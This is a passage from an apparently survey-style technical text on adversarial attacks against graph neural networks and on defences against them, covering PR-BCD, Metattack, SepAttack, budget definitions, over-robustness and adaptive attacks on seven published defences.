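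Suppose that the budget is two flips and only five are possible. After a gradient step the values add up to 2.5, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from each. The last columns show three random draws from the projected values:

| Possible flip | After gradient step | After projection | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | flip | flip | – |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | flip | – | flip |
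| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | flip | – |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | flip | – |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

The projection keeps the expected number of flips at two, but an individual draw can contain more. Draw 2 has three flips, so the attacker discards it. The attacker then keeps whichever of the other two draws has the higher loss.

The final attack can be weaker than it appeared during the search, because the search computed gradients on a graph with fractional edges, which the final graph does not have. Mujkanovic and colleagues list this relaxation gap and poor scaling as the main drawbacks of PGD on graphs. They also regard greedy attacks as relatively weak, although one greedy run for a large budget yields attacks for all smaller budgets.

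A greedy gradient attack can, however, lower accuracy more than PGD does. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended GCN on Cora-ML by changing up to 10% of the edges. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.2% under PGD and to 64.1% under the greedy attack.

### PR-BCD and larger graphs

PGD must store a value for every pair of nodes. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, the full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 gigabytes, and the attack needs about 20 gigabytes. For a graph of 2.4 million products, the matrix alone would take 24 terabytes, while a list of the existing edges takes 2.5 gigabytes.

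Geisler and colleagues avoided this cost with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small, changing sample of pairs:

1. Draw a random block of pairs, usually larger than the budget, and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these probabilities and project them so that their sum stays within the budget.
3. Replace the pairs whose probability is still zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block is above zero, replace the lower half instead.
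4. Repeat the last two steps many times, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune those that remain.
5. Draw several sets of flips from the final probabilities and keep the strongest set within the budget.

Memory use now grows with the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes. On a large graph the attack never examines most pairs, but it keeps useful flips in the block once it finds them. On small graphs PR-BCD was about as strong as full PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though a longer search could make up for a smaller block.

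On a graph of 169,300 papers, training the network and running the attack took less than two minutes. On the product graph, flipping roughly 2% of the edges, which is more than a million flips, reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores edges. Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers, using a GNN designed for very large graphs.

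"Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale" reports that its single-node PR-BCD attack was slightly stronger than Nettack on Cora-ML against every architecture tested. The paper attributes this to Nettack's use of a linearised surrogate, whereas PR-BCD attacks the actual model.

A more recent comparison found smaller differences between methods than their separate papers might suggest. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tuned every model by the same procedure and repeated each test over five splits of the data. They also chose 50 targets that included the nodes with the most and fewest links, because they considered that Nettack's way of choosing targets under-represents well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. With a budget of one edge, these shares of targets on Cora became misclassified by an undefended GCN:

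| Attack | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline (L1D-RND) | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 31.7% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 32.8% |

The baseline chooses edges based on node degrees and features, without using a gradient or a surrogate model. The other four attacks did about twice as well and were within five points of one another. PR-BCD was the strongest attack for evasion and Nettack for poisoning. In this test the attacker did not know the victim model's architecture and used a fixed surrogate, so PR-BCD lost the advantage of attacking the victim model directly.

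### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

An image attacker has a separate budget for each picture. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a whole graph must divide one budget among thousands of nodes, so the choice of loss matters more.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can influence only one of two nodes. The network already misclassifies the first, giving its correct class a probability of 5%. Lowering this to 2.5% raises the loss by 0.69 without creating a new error. The second node's correct class has a probability of 55%. Lowering this to 45% creates an error but raises the loss by only 0.20. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the first node.

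Geisler and colleagues saw this on large graphs, where the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. The remedy is a loss based on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and is positive when the prediction is correct. The next table gives the slope of four losses for two classes, with margins measured in raw class scores. A larger number means the attack gains more from slightly lowering that node's margin.

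| Loss | Misclassified (margin −3) | Barely correct (margin 0.5) | Confidently correct (margin 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss, which graph researchers took from image attacks, ignores nodes that the model already misclassifies. However, it gives confident and fragile predictions equal weight, so an attack could use its whole budget on confident nodes without changing any predictions.

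Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that the network still classifies correctly. With a greedy attack on PubMed, it lowered accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did, but with PGD it helped very little. Geisler and colleagues suggest that a node drops out of the loss once it is misclassified, so it no longer contributes to the gradient for the flips that caused the error. The next projection reduces the probabilities of those flips, and the node may be classified correctly again.

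The tanh margin applies tanh to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. This loss is steepest where the prediction changes and nearly flat far from that point. A node just past the point still contributes to the gradient, so the attack pushes it further before moving on to other nodes. Geisler and colleagues used this loss for PR-BCD, and Mujkanovic and colleagues adopted it for many of their attacks on whole graphs. With a single target, the budget is not shared among nodes, and the plain margin works well.

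### Metattack and differentiation through training

The attacks so far either treat the trained weights as fixed or compute the flips on a fixed surrogate and rely on them still working after retraining. A poisoning attacker wants the flips that do the most damage after the network has trained on them. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) addresses this problem with Metattack, which optimises the graph itself to lower the network's accuracy across the whole graph.

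Training is a sequence of steps, each of which computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α · ∇L(wₜ, G)

where wₜ are the weights after t steps, α is the learning rate, L is the training loss and G is the graph. Every step depends on G, so the final weights do too. Metattack differentiates through the whole sequence, back to the initial weights, to find how a change in each edge would affect the loss after training. Zügner and Günnemann call the result the meta-gradient.

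Adding an edge can change a test node's score by changing the weights learned in training, as a network with one weight w shows. Suppose a training node has an averaged feature h and a desired score of 1, and the network gives it the score w × h. The training loss is (wh − 1)². Starting from w = 0, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives w = h. A test node elsewhere in the graph has an averaged feature of 1, so its score after training is also h. If the attacker adds an edge that lowers the training node's h from 1 to 0.5, the test node's score falls from 1 to 0.5, although nothing near the test node has changed. A gradient computed with w fixed would show no effect on the test node.

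Metattack trains a linearised GCN and computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes. It reverses the sign for existing edges, because the attacker can only delete those. It then makes the most damaging permitted flip, retrains on the altered graph and repeats until it has used up the budget.

The attacker does not know the test labels, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for the test loss. One is the loss on the labelled training nodes, since a network that cannot fit these will probably do badly elsewhere. The other is the loss on the unlabelled nodes, computed with labels that the attacker's own model predicts.

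Differentiating through training takes a lot of time and memory. One approximation that needs less of both trains the network and then treats the final weights as fixed, which ignores the effect in the one-weight example. Another sums the ordinary gradients from successive training steps.

Zügner and Günnemann report that small changes to the graph could make a GNN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores links, even though the attacker had no access to the GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks using meta-gradients almost always beat evasion attacks transferred to a retrained model. They often obtained even stronger attacks with Meta-PGD, which replaces Metattack's greedy choice with PGD. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same principle with PR-BCD to attack larger graphs.

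### Node injection

An attacker on a social network may find it easier to open new accounts than to alter links between existing ones. Node injection adds fake nodes and leaves the original edges in place. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes one such poisoning attack, NIPA, which first adds isolated fake nodes. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) then links them to other nodes and labels them one at a time. The attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy while keeping the graph statistically similar to the original.

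### SepAttack and changes to features

Most research on graph robustness concerns changes to edges. Attacks on node features are closer to attacks on images when the features are continuous, because the attacker can change them in small steps, but the damage still spreads through the graph. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives a formula for a strong feature attack that needs no gradient.

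The derivation uses the same simplification as Nettack, removing the function between the layers. If the features change by ΔX, the raw class scores of a two-layer GCN then change by Â²ΔXW. The attacker maximises the size of this change while keeping the sum of the squared feature changes at or below γ. For binary features, such as the presence of a word, this relaxes the real problem, in which each entry must remain 0 or 1.

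The optimum is

ΔX = √γ · v · wᵀ

where v is a column with one number per node and w is a direction in feature space. The matrix has rank one, meaning that every node's features move along the same line, by different amounts. The direction w is the one that the combined weights amplify most, and it doesn't depend on the graph. The amounts in v depend only on the graph, and are proportional to the square root of each node's number of links, counting its self-link.

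The four linked documents from the introduction have 3, 3, 4 and 2 links on this count. Their entries in v are 0.50, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.41, so they receive 25%, 25%, 33% and 17% of the squared budget. Multiplying v by Â gives v again, so the change keeps its full size through both layers. If the attacker had put the whole budget into document 4, the change would have shrunk to 48% of its original size after two layers. Well-connected nodes get a larger share because the aim is to disturb the graph as a whole. This is consistent with the finding that their own predictions are harder to change by flipping edges.

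Mafi and colleagues call the attack SepAttack. Its speed advantage comes from a version for single targets, which uses a different formula. In this version, the amount for each node depends on how strongly that node influences the target, and the direction is the one that most favours the runner-up class over the correct one. On Cora, it took 5 milliseconds per target, about 70 times faster than Nettack restricted to features, which took 352. On Citeseer, it was about 35 times faster.

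SepAttack was also somewhat more effective. With five feature changes applied directly to the target, it succeeded on 23.0% of Cora targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack. Both rates are lower than those for edge attacks, although the budgets are not equivalent.

The theorem depends on the linearisation. Mafi and colleagues state that the relaxed optimum also bounds the damage to the real network, but it does not do so for every GCN. Consider a single node with one feature x, whose first layer computes x and −x and whose second layer adds them. Without the function between the layers, the sum is always zero and no attack has any effect. The usual function replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the output the absolute value of x, so changing x from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

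The approximation also weakened the attack in practice. At the same budget on Cora-ML, SepAttack lowered a real GCN's accuracy by 57.4 points, while a 40-step PGD attack lowered it by 76.2. On PubMed, SepAttack lowered accuracy by 43.7 points and PGD by 64.1. SepAttack did better than PGD on three small web-page graphs where linked nodes tend to have different labels. On Wisconsin, for example, it raised the error rate to 73.7% on average, compared with 65.9% for PGD.

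Mafi and colleagues also built a training method, SepAT, from the formula. At each training step, it shifts the features forwards and backwards along SepAttack's direction and penalises the resulting changes in the network's output. This avoids the repeated gradient steps that make ordinary adversarial training compute-intensive. Under SepAttack, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. On PubMed, accuracy under attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. Mafi and colleagues did not test SepAT against adaptive attacks that use other directions, so the gains do not establish resistance to feature attacks in general.

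## What counts as a small change to a graph

Image researchers accept a small limit on pixel changes because anyone who looks at the altered photograph still sees the same object. Looking at it shows both whether people would notice the change and whether the original label is still correct. Nobody can check a graph of several thousand nodes by looking at it. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack on a graph as an "imperceptible" perturbation, but the definition only requires the change to be small and includes no test of whether anyone could perceive it.

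A change to a graph can be hard to notice and still change the best prediction. Two extra links in a database of thousands of papers would probably escape notice, but if both are added to a paper that had only one link, they may change the best guess about its subject.

### Substitutes for looking

The most common substitute is a limit on the number of edge changes. For attacks on a whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues let the attacker change 5% of the edges after training, or 2.5% before it. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) count 5,278 edges in Cora (published counts differ slightly), so a 5% limit allows 263 changes anywhere in the graph. The average document has 3.9 links, so the attacker could cut off about 67 typical documents or give a single document 263 new neighbours.

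A degree-relative budget limits the changes to each target according to its degree, or number of links. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the limit at the target's degree, and Nettack usually allows two more changes. But a budget equal to the degree still lets the attacker delete all of the target's links. With Nettack's two extra changes, the attacker can replace the entire neighbourhood of any node that has one or two links. Such budgets matter because most documents in Cora have five links or fewer.

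Nettack also tries to preserve the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. Gosch and colleagues show that this constraint rules out little. Suppose biology papers A and B share a link, and so do physics papers C and D. The attacker replaces these two links with A–D and C–B. Every paper has as many links as before, but each new link joins a biology paper to a physics paper. By repeating the swap, an attacker can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one without changing any node's degree. If A has as many links as C, and B as many as D, the swap also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Other researchers have proposed degree assortativity as a measure of unnoticeability.

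Many attacks link nodes that have little in common, so a rule could forbid such links or a defence could delete them. Feature similarity therefore looks more promising, but Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can search among the edges that would pass the filter. For example, some physics papers use much the same vocabulary as biology papers. Linking a biology paper to several of these may lead the network to classify it as physics, even though its neighbours' features stay close to its own. A related measure compares each node's features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. According to Gosch and colleagues, it detects injected nodes quite well but hardly responds to changed edges.

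Researchers can also measure the size of a change by a statistic that matters in a particular field. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) chose short cycles, because launderers often send money back and forth between two accounts or around a loop of three. They penalised their attack for changing the number of these cycles. On synthetic graphs with 10% of the edges rerouted, a small penalty removed most of the change in the cycle counts and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor tracking other statistics might still detect the attack.

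### Over-robustness

All these measures compare the altered graph with the original, but none of them shows whether the original label is still correct. To check this, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs using a process they knew exactly, so they could calculate a node's most probable label before and after an attack.

Their main process, a contextual stochastic block model, assigns each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes at random. It links two nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not. These values give each node about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, as in Cora. Each node also gets 21 features, drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the class. The two centres are K standard deviations apart. At K = 0.1 the features are almost useless for predicting the class, and at K = 5 they are nearly always enough to identify it.

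Gosch and colleagues then added one new node at a time and had a classifier label it. For each K, they used ten training graphs and 1,000 new nodes per graph. Their reference was the Bayes classifier, which no other classifier can beat in accuracy on average. It uses the generating process and all the existing labels to pick the more probable class for the new node.

The arithmetic behind its choice is simple. A link to a given node is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as probable if the new node shares that node's class. On a logarithmic scale, each link therefore contributes about 1.4 in favour of the neighbour's class. With two classes of equal size, the evidence for the new node's original class is

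s + 1.4 × (links within the class − links outside it)

where s is the evidence from the features, which averages K²/2. The Bayes classifier changes its answer when the total becomes negative.

When K is 1, s is typically 0.5, so a node with three links inside its class and one outside has a total of 0.5 + 2.8 = 3.3. Adding two links to the other class lowers the total to 0.5, and adding a third lowers it to −0.9, so three new links change the correct label of a node that had four links. The features count for more when K is larger, typically as much as three links at K = 3 and about nine at K = 5.

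The top two rows of the table show how well the Bayes classifier does on unaltered graphs. The lower rows give the percentage of nodes whose correct label changed when Gosch and colleagues added links to nodes in the other class.

| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 50.8% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy from features and links | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
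| Label changes after 1 added link | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 added links | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 3 added links | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| After as many as the node's degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| After the degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Where links carry useful information, the standard Nettack budget allows changes that alter the correct label of most nodes. It also allows genuine adversarial examples, in which the network's prediction changes but the Bayes classifier's does not.

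Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust at a node if a permitted change alters the correct label but not the network's prediction. The extreme case is a network that ignores links. No edge attack can change its predictions, so it scores perfectly on an ordinary robustness test. But at K = 1, a classifier whose prediction stays the same under every change of three links is wrong on 47% of the altered graphs used for the table.

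To measure over-robustness, they compared the average number of changes a network withstands with the average number it withstands while the correct label still holds, both relative to the node's degree. If these averages were 1.0 and 0.7, 30% of the measured robustness would be over-robustness. For a GCN at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness was 30.3% when the attacker linked each target to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack. All the graph networks they tested were over-robust wherever links mattered.

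Part of the GCN's over-robustness may come from missing information. The Bayes classifier uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, while an ordinary GCN uses only their features when it makes a prediction. Gosch and colleagues supplied those labels through label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and combines them with the network's predictions. This lowered the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing its accuracy.

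They also proved that, for a single newly added node, the Bayes classifier is both as accurate and as robust as possible when robustness counts only changes that preserve the label and over-robustness counts as an error. Robustness in this sense can therefore be achieved without reducing accuracy. The proof assumes that the functions available in training include the Bayes classifier, but it is not yet known whether common graph networks can represent it.

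### From synthetic graphs to real ones

The percentages in the table do not transfer directly to Cora or any other real graph. They depend heavily on K, ranging from 9.1% to 100% at a budget of the degree plus two, and a real graph has no known K. The model also has two classes where Cora has seven, and its links depend only on class, whereas real authors also cite colleagues, well-known papers and papers they read recently.

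Many real graphs have a few nodes with very many links, which the block model does not produce. To test whether this simplification mattered, Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second process that does produce such nodes, and found similar levels of over-robustness. With this process they could also run Nettack with and without its check on the degree distribution. The check made almost no difference to the over-robustness they measured, which supports the argument from swapped links.

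Gosch and colleagues had no Bayes classifier for real data, so they could only look for similar behaviour. They trained a GCN on Cora-ML and linked each test node to similar nodes of one other class until the prediction changed. Nodes with a single original link required a median of more than ten added links. A paper's one original link seems unlikely to outweigh ten new ones, but the paper's words may identify its subject well enough to justify the prediction. Gosch and colleagues therefore only conjecture that the GCN is over-robust on Cora-ML, and only for the quarter of nodes that withstood the most changes. The attack was also deliberately weak, so other choices of links might have changed the predictions with fewer additions.

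The finding undermines the scores more than the comparisons between networks. On the synthetic graphs, the networks ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the researchers accounted for changed labels. Under weak attacks, accounting for changed labels sometimes changed the order.

### Which nodes a test includes

The choice of target nodes also affects the result. Most researchers pick targets as in the Nettack experiment, partly by the model's confidence and partly at random, without considering degree. Since most nodes in citation networks have few links, few randomly chosen targets are well connected.

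Ngo and colleagues instead chose the ten nodes with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin and ten at random. They ran seven poisoning attacks on four undefended networks across three homophilic graphs. Misclassification rates for the high-degree nodes were only 0.05 to 0.28, while low-degree and low-margin nodes remained vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues conclude that tests which ignore degree overstate how strong the attacks are and how fragile the networks are, especially since many real graphs have much higher average degrees than Cora.

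This is partly because their budget was one to five edges per target, whatever the target's degree. In Zügner and colleagues' test, where the budget grew with the degree, well-connected nodes had almost no such advantage.

In Gosch and colleagues' model, the correct label changes most easily for nodes with few links, so some of the errors that researchers count against the network on these nodes may be reasonable responses to a different neighbourhood. Errors on a node with 100 links after five changes are much harder to justify in this way.

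The best way to select targets depends on the purpose. A random sample estimates the risk to a typical node, which on Cora has few links. Ngo and colleagues' selection heavily over-represents well-connected nodes, which is useful if errors on those nodes do more harm. Reporting results separately by degree would serve both purposes.

### What a real attacker can change

Whether changing a node's links should change its label depends on what the label describes. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account on a social network. The account has become malicious, so a detector that still labels it honest is wrong. But a money launderer who reroutes payments is still a money launderer, so the detector should keep its original label even if the new links make the account look innocent. In this case, even the Bayes classifier might misclassify the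 account.

In chemistry, the correct label depends on the links. Graphs of molecules often leave out the hydrogen atoms, so ethanol becomes a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen. Deleting the bond between the carbons and joining the loose carbon to the oxygen gives dimethyl ether. Ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas, so a model that predicts boiling points should change its answer after these two edits. An edge budget without chemical rules would also allow impossible molecules, such as one with five bonds on a carbon atom.

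A malware author controls the whole program and can add functions or calls that do nothing. Deleting calls is harder because the malware must still work. The number of changed edges in the call graph is a poor measure of difficulty, since adding a thousand useless calls may take less work than removing one essential call.

Node injection suits shopping and review sites, where an attacker can open accounts and post ratings but cannot delete other customers' purchases. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies groups that add their own nodes to make several fraudulent nodes look harmless at once, in cases of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. The attack generates the features and links of all the added nodes together and decides how many links each one receives. It outperformed earlier injection attacks on five real graphs.

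Heijmans and colleagues set much tighter limits in their study of money laundering, which used two synthetic bank transaction datasets from IBM. Their attacker could change only illicit transactions, and only by sending the money to a different criminal account. The sender, amount and time stayed the same, and the attacker could not add or remove transactions. The labels remained correct because the rerouted payments still moved illicit money between criminals.

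The measure of detection was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most illicit transactions with few false alarms. Rerouting up to half of the illicit transactions lowered this score by as much as a fifth. Rerouting 5% or fewer lowered it by less than 5%, and random rerouting lowered it much less than the optimised attack did. These limits are still generous to the attacker, who knows the model's weights and can use every criminal account in the data, as if all the launderers worked together.

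The same paper's tests on synthetic patterns are harder to interpret. One task was to recognise whether an account lay on a cycle of five or six transactions, and the attacker could reroute any edge. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the attack reduced detection of these cycles from near-perfect to below 60%. But rerouting a transaction can break the cycle, and the attack's objective compares predictions on the altered graph with the original labels. If the reported scores also use the original labels, some of the predictions counted as errors are correct, because the account is no longer on a cycle.

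## Defences for graph networks and the attacks designed against them

Attacks such as Nettack tend to link nodes that have little in common, and the added links often don't fit the larger pattern of the graph. Many defences delete or discount edges with these traits, so an attacker who knows about the defence can try to add edges that lack them.

Mujkanovic and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the CISPA research centre, tested how much difference this knowledge makes. They classified 49 published defences by whether they mainly changed the graph, the training or the architecture, and found that hardly any had been tested against an adaptive attack. They then chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each type, and fixed the choice before running any experiments.

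### Seven defences

Jaccard-GCN cleans the graph before passing it to an ordinary GCN. For each edge, it computes the two nodes' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two papers contain 20 and 15 listed words and share only one, their similarity is 1/34, or about 0.03. Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold. The method relies on homophily, because it treats links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious.

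SVD-GCN also cleans the graph first, but uses the links instead of the features. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the strongest patterns of connection and discards the rest. If 50 papers all cite much the same ten classics, a single pattern describes most of those links. A lone link between two obscure papers belongs to no strong pattern, so it almost vanishes. The method is based on the observation that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weaker patterns.

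ProGNN learns a cleaned graph during training by alternating between updating the graph's edge weights and updating the GCN. Besides classification errors, its loss penalises graphs that differ greatly from the observed one, have many edges, have high rank or connect nodes with different features.

At each training step, GRAND makes several copies of the graph's features, erases all the features of randomly chosen nodes in each copy, and spreads what remains along the edges. A small network then classifies every copy, and the loss penalises differences between its predictions for the copies. This discourages the network from depending on any single neighbour. GRAND is the only one of the seven defences that doesn't build on a GCN.

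Before every layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the current features of linked nodes, which is 1 when the feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It removes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the remaining neighbours in proportion to their similarity. If a node's three neighbours have similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, GNNGuard drops the third and gives the first two shares of 0.67 and 0.33. It then adjusts these shares further and smooths them across layers.

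RGCN represents each node's features by Gaussian distributions and gives less weight to features with a high variance. It multiplies each feature by e^(−γv), where v is the feature's variance and γ is a hyperparameter. With γ at 1, a feature with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight and one with a variance of 2 keeps 14%. The distributions describe the nodes' features instead of the network's weights, so RGCN is not a Bayesian neural network in the usual sense.

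Soft-Median, which Geisler and colleagues introduced together with PR-BCD, replaces the average over neighbours with a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight shrinks rapidly with its distance from the median. Suppose four neighbours have feature values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, and the attacker added the neighbour with the value 9.0. The mean is 3.0, but the median is 1.05, so Soft-Median gives a result close to 1. Unlike an exact median, this result changes smoothly as the values change. The full defence also replaces each node's direct links with weighted connections to as many as 64 nodes in the surrounding graph.

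### Adapting the attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the weights and the defence. Most of the work lay in obtaining useful gradients, and each defence required different changes:

| Defence | Main changes to the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Restrict Nettack to edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Replace the low-rank step with an approximation that has stable gradients |
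| ProGNN | Compute flips on several trained copies and leave out the low-rank term |
| GRAND | Keep the random choices fixed and start from flips that worked on ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Move the similarity cut-off so that it does not block gradients |
| RGCN | Almost none, since an ordinary gradient attack is already strong |
| Soft-Median | Measure distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

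These changes applied only while the attacker searched for flips. The final test always used the complete defence.

SVD-GCN repairs an attacked graph by computing LRA(A + ΔA), a low-rank approximation of the original adjacency matrix A plus the attacker's flips ΔA. Nettack does badly against this defence because it uses its budget on edges that the approximation filters out. Gradient attacks also do badly, because a tiny change to the graph can greatly alter the patterns that the approximation finds, which makes the gradient unstable. The same problem, known as obfuscated gradients, misled the designers of several image defences.

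The attacker can avoid differentiating through the approximation by replacing it, during the search, with

LRA(A) + ΔA ∘ W

where ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The first term depends only on the original graph, so it stays constant. The second is a simple multiplication with a stable gradient. Each entry of W estimates how much of a flip would survive the approximation.

The attacker computes W from the eigenvectors that the approximation keeps. Each eigenvector describes one pattern of connection and has one number per node. A node's score is the sum of its squared numbers across these eigenvectors and lies between 0 and 1. The weight of a flip is the average of its two nodes' scores. A few nodes have most of the large numbers, so only those nodes get high scores.

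Suppose a famous paper has a score of 0.90 and two obscure papers have scores of 0.05 and 0.03. A link between the first obscure paper and the famous one has a weight of 0.475, and a link between the two obscure papers has a weight of 0.04. An attacker who ignored the defence might estimate that the link between the obscure papers raises the loss by 3.0 and the link to the famous paper by only 1.0. Weighting changes these figures to 0.12 and about 0.48, so an attacker who applies the weights chooses the link to the famous paper.

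The method assumes that the eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction after the attack, which Mujkanovic and colleagues found holds in practice. Changing only 2% of Cora-ML's edges, or about 100 flips, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. Links to nodes of high degree were particularly effective, as expected from the weights. An earlier adaptive attack by SVD-GCN's designers had much milder effects, even though it allowed fractional edges that a real attacker could not create.

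Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error. Flips that worked on one trained copy failed on another trained from a different random seed. The solution was to train several copies and pick one at random for each PGD step, so that the flips would not depend on the peculiarities of one copy. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

### How much robustness remained

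A defence may do well at one budget and badly at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted the accuracy left by the strongest attack at each budget and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area, since nearly every target was misclassified before the budget reached twice its number of edges. Attacks on the whole graph have no such end point, so they measured only up to the budget where accuracy fell to that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores edges. Beyond that budget, a user would do better to ignore the graph and use the MLP instead.

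The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is the area between a network's accuracy curve and the MLP's accuracy, scaled so that the MLP scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. Suppose the MLP is 60% accurate, and a defended network's accuracy starts at 84% and falls in a straight line to 60% when the attacker has changed 8% of the edges. Before scaling, the area is half of 24 × 8, or 96. If a stronger attack lowers the network's accuracy to 60% by changing only 4.8% of the edges, the area is 57.6, which is 40% less.

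The average reduction was also 40% when they replaced ordinary attacks with adaptive ones. The ordinary attacks were transfer attacks, computed on an undefended GCN and then applied to the defence, as in most earlier papers. The 40% is a reduction in the area measures, not a 40-point fall in accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons.

Almost half of the seven defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and Soft-Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Poor configuration is unlikely to explain these results. Many of the defences had done badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned all seven to improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. They tuned the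 GCN in the same way.

The evaluation was not entirely independent of the methods it tested, because Geisler, one of its two lead authors, had also led the work on Soft-Median. However, the new attacks also lowered the estimate of Soft-Median's robustness, which its designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The other main limitation is that the comparison covers only two small citation networks, because most of the defences were too slow for larger graphs.

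The defences also had different weaknesses. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median. One reason, suggested by the median example, may be that adding an extreme neighbour has little influence, while removing genuine neighbours can shift the median without adding anything that looks unusual.

Designing a new attack for every defence takes work, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a preliminary test. A new defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the attack designed for a defence was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases in their transfer tests. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs altered to attack it.

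Almost all of this work concerns changes to edges. Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN was also designed to handle changed features. In preliminary tests, it was little more robust than an undefended GCN, even against feature attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

### The benchmark in which GNNGuard did well

GNNGuard looks far stronger in the benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026. They ran seven attacks against defended and undefended networks on six graphs, in up to 453,461 training runs. They attacked only nodes that the network had classified correctly, and counted how many it then misclassified. On the three homophilic citation networks, with a budget of one edge per target, the averages over all seven attacks were:

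| Network | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| GNNGuard | 5.0% | 5.9% |

GRAND came second, but the typical defence was much weaker, so GNNGuard is an exception even within the benchmark. Across budgets of one to five edges, average misclassification on these graphs ranged from 20% to 41% with a defence, compared with 28% to 52% without one.

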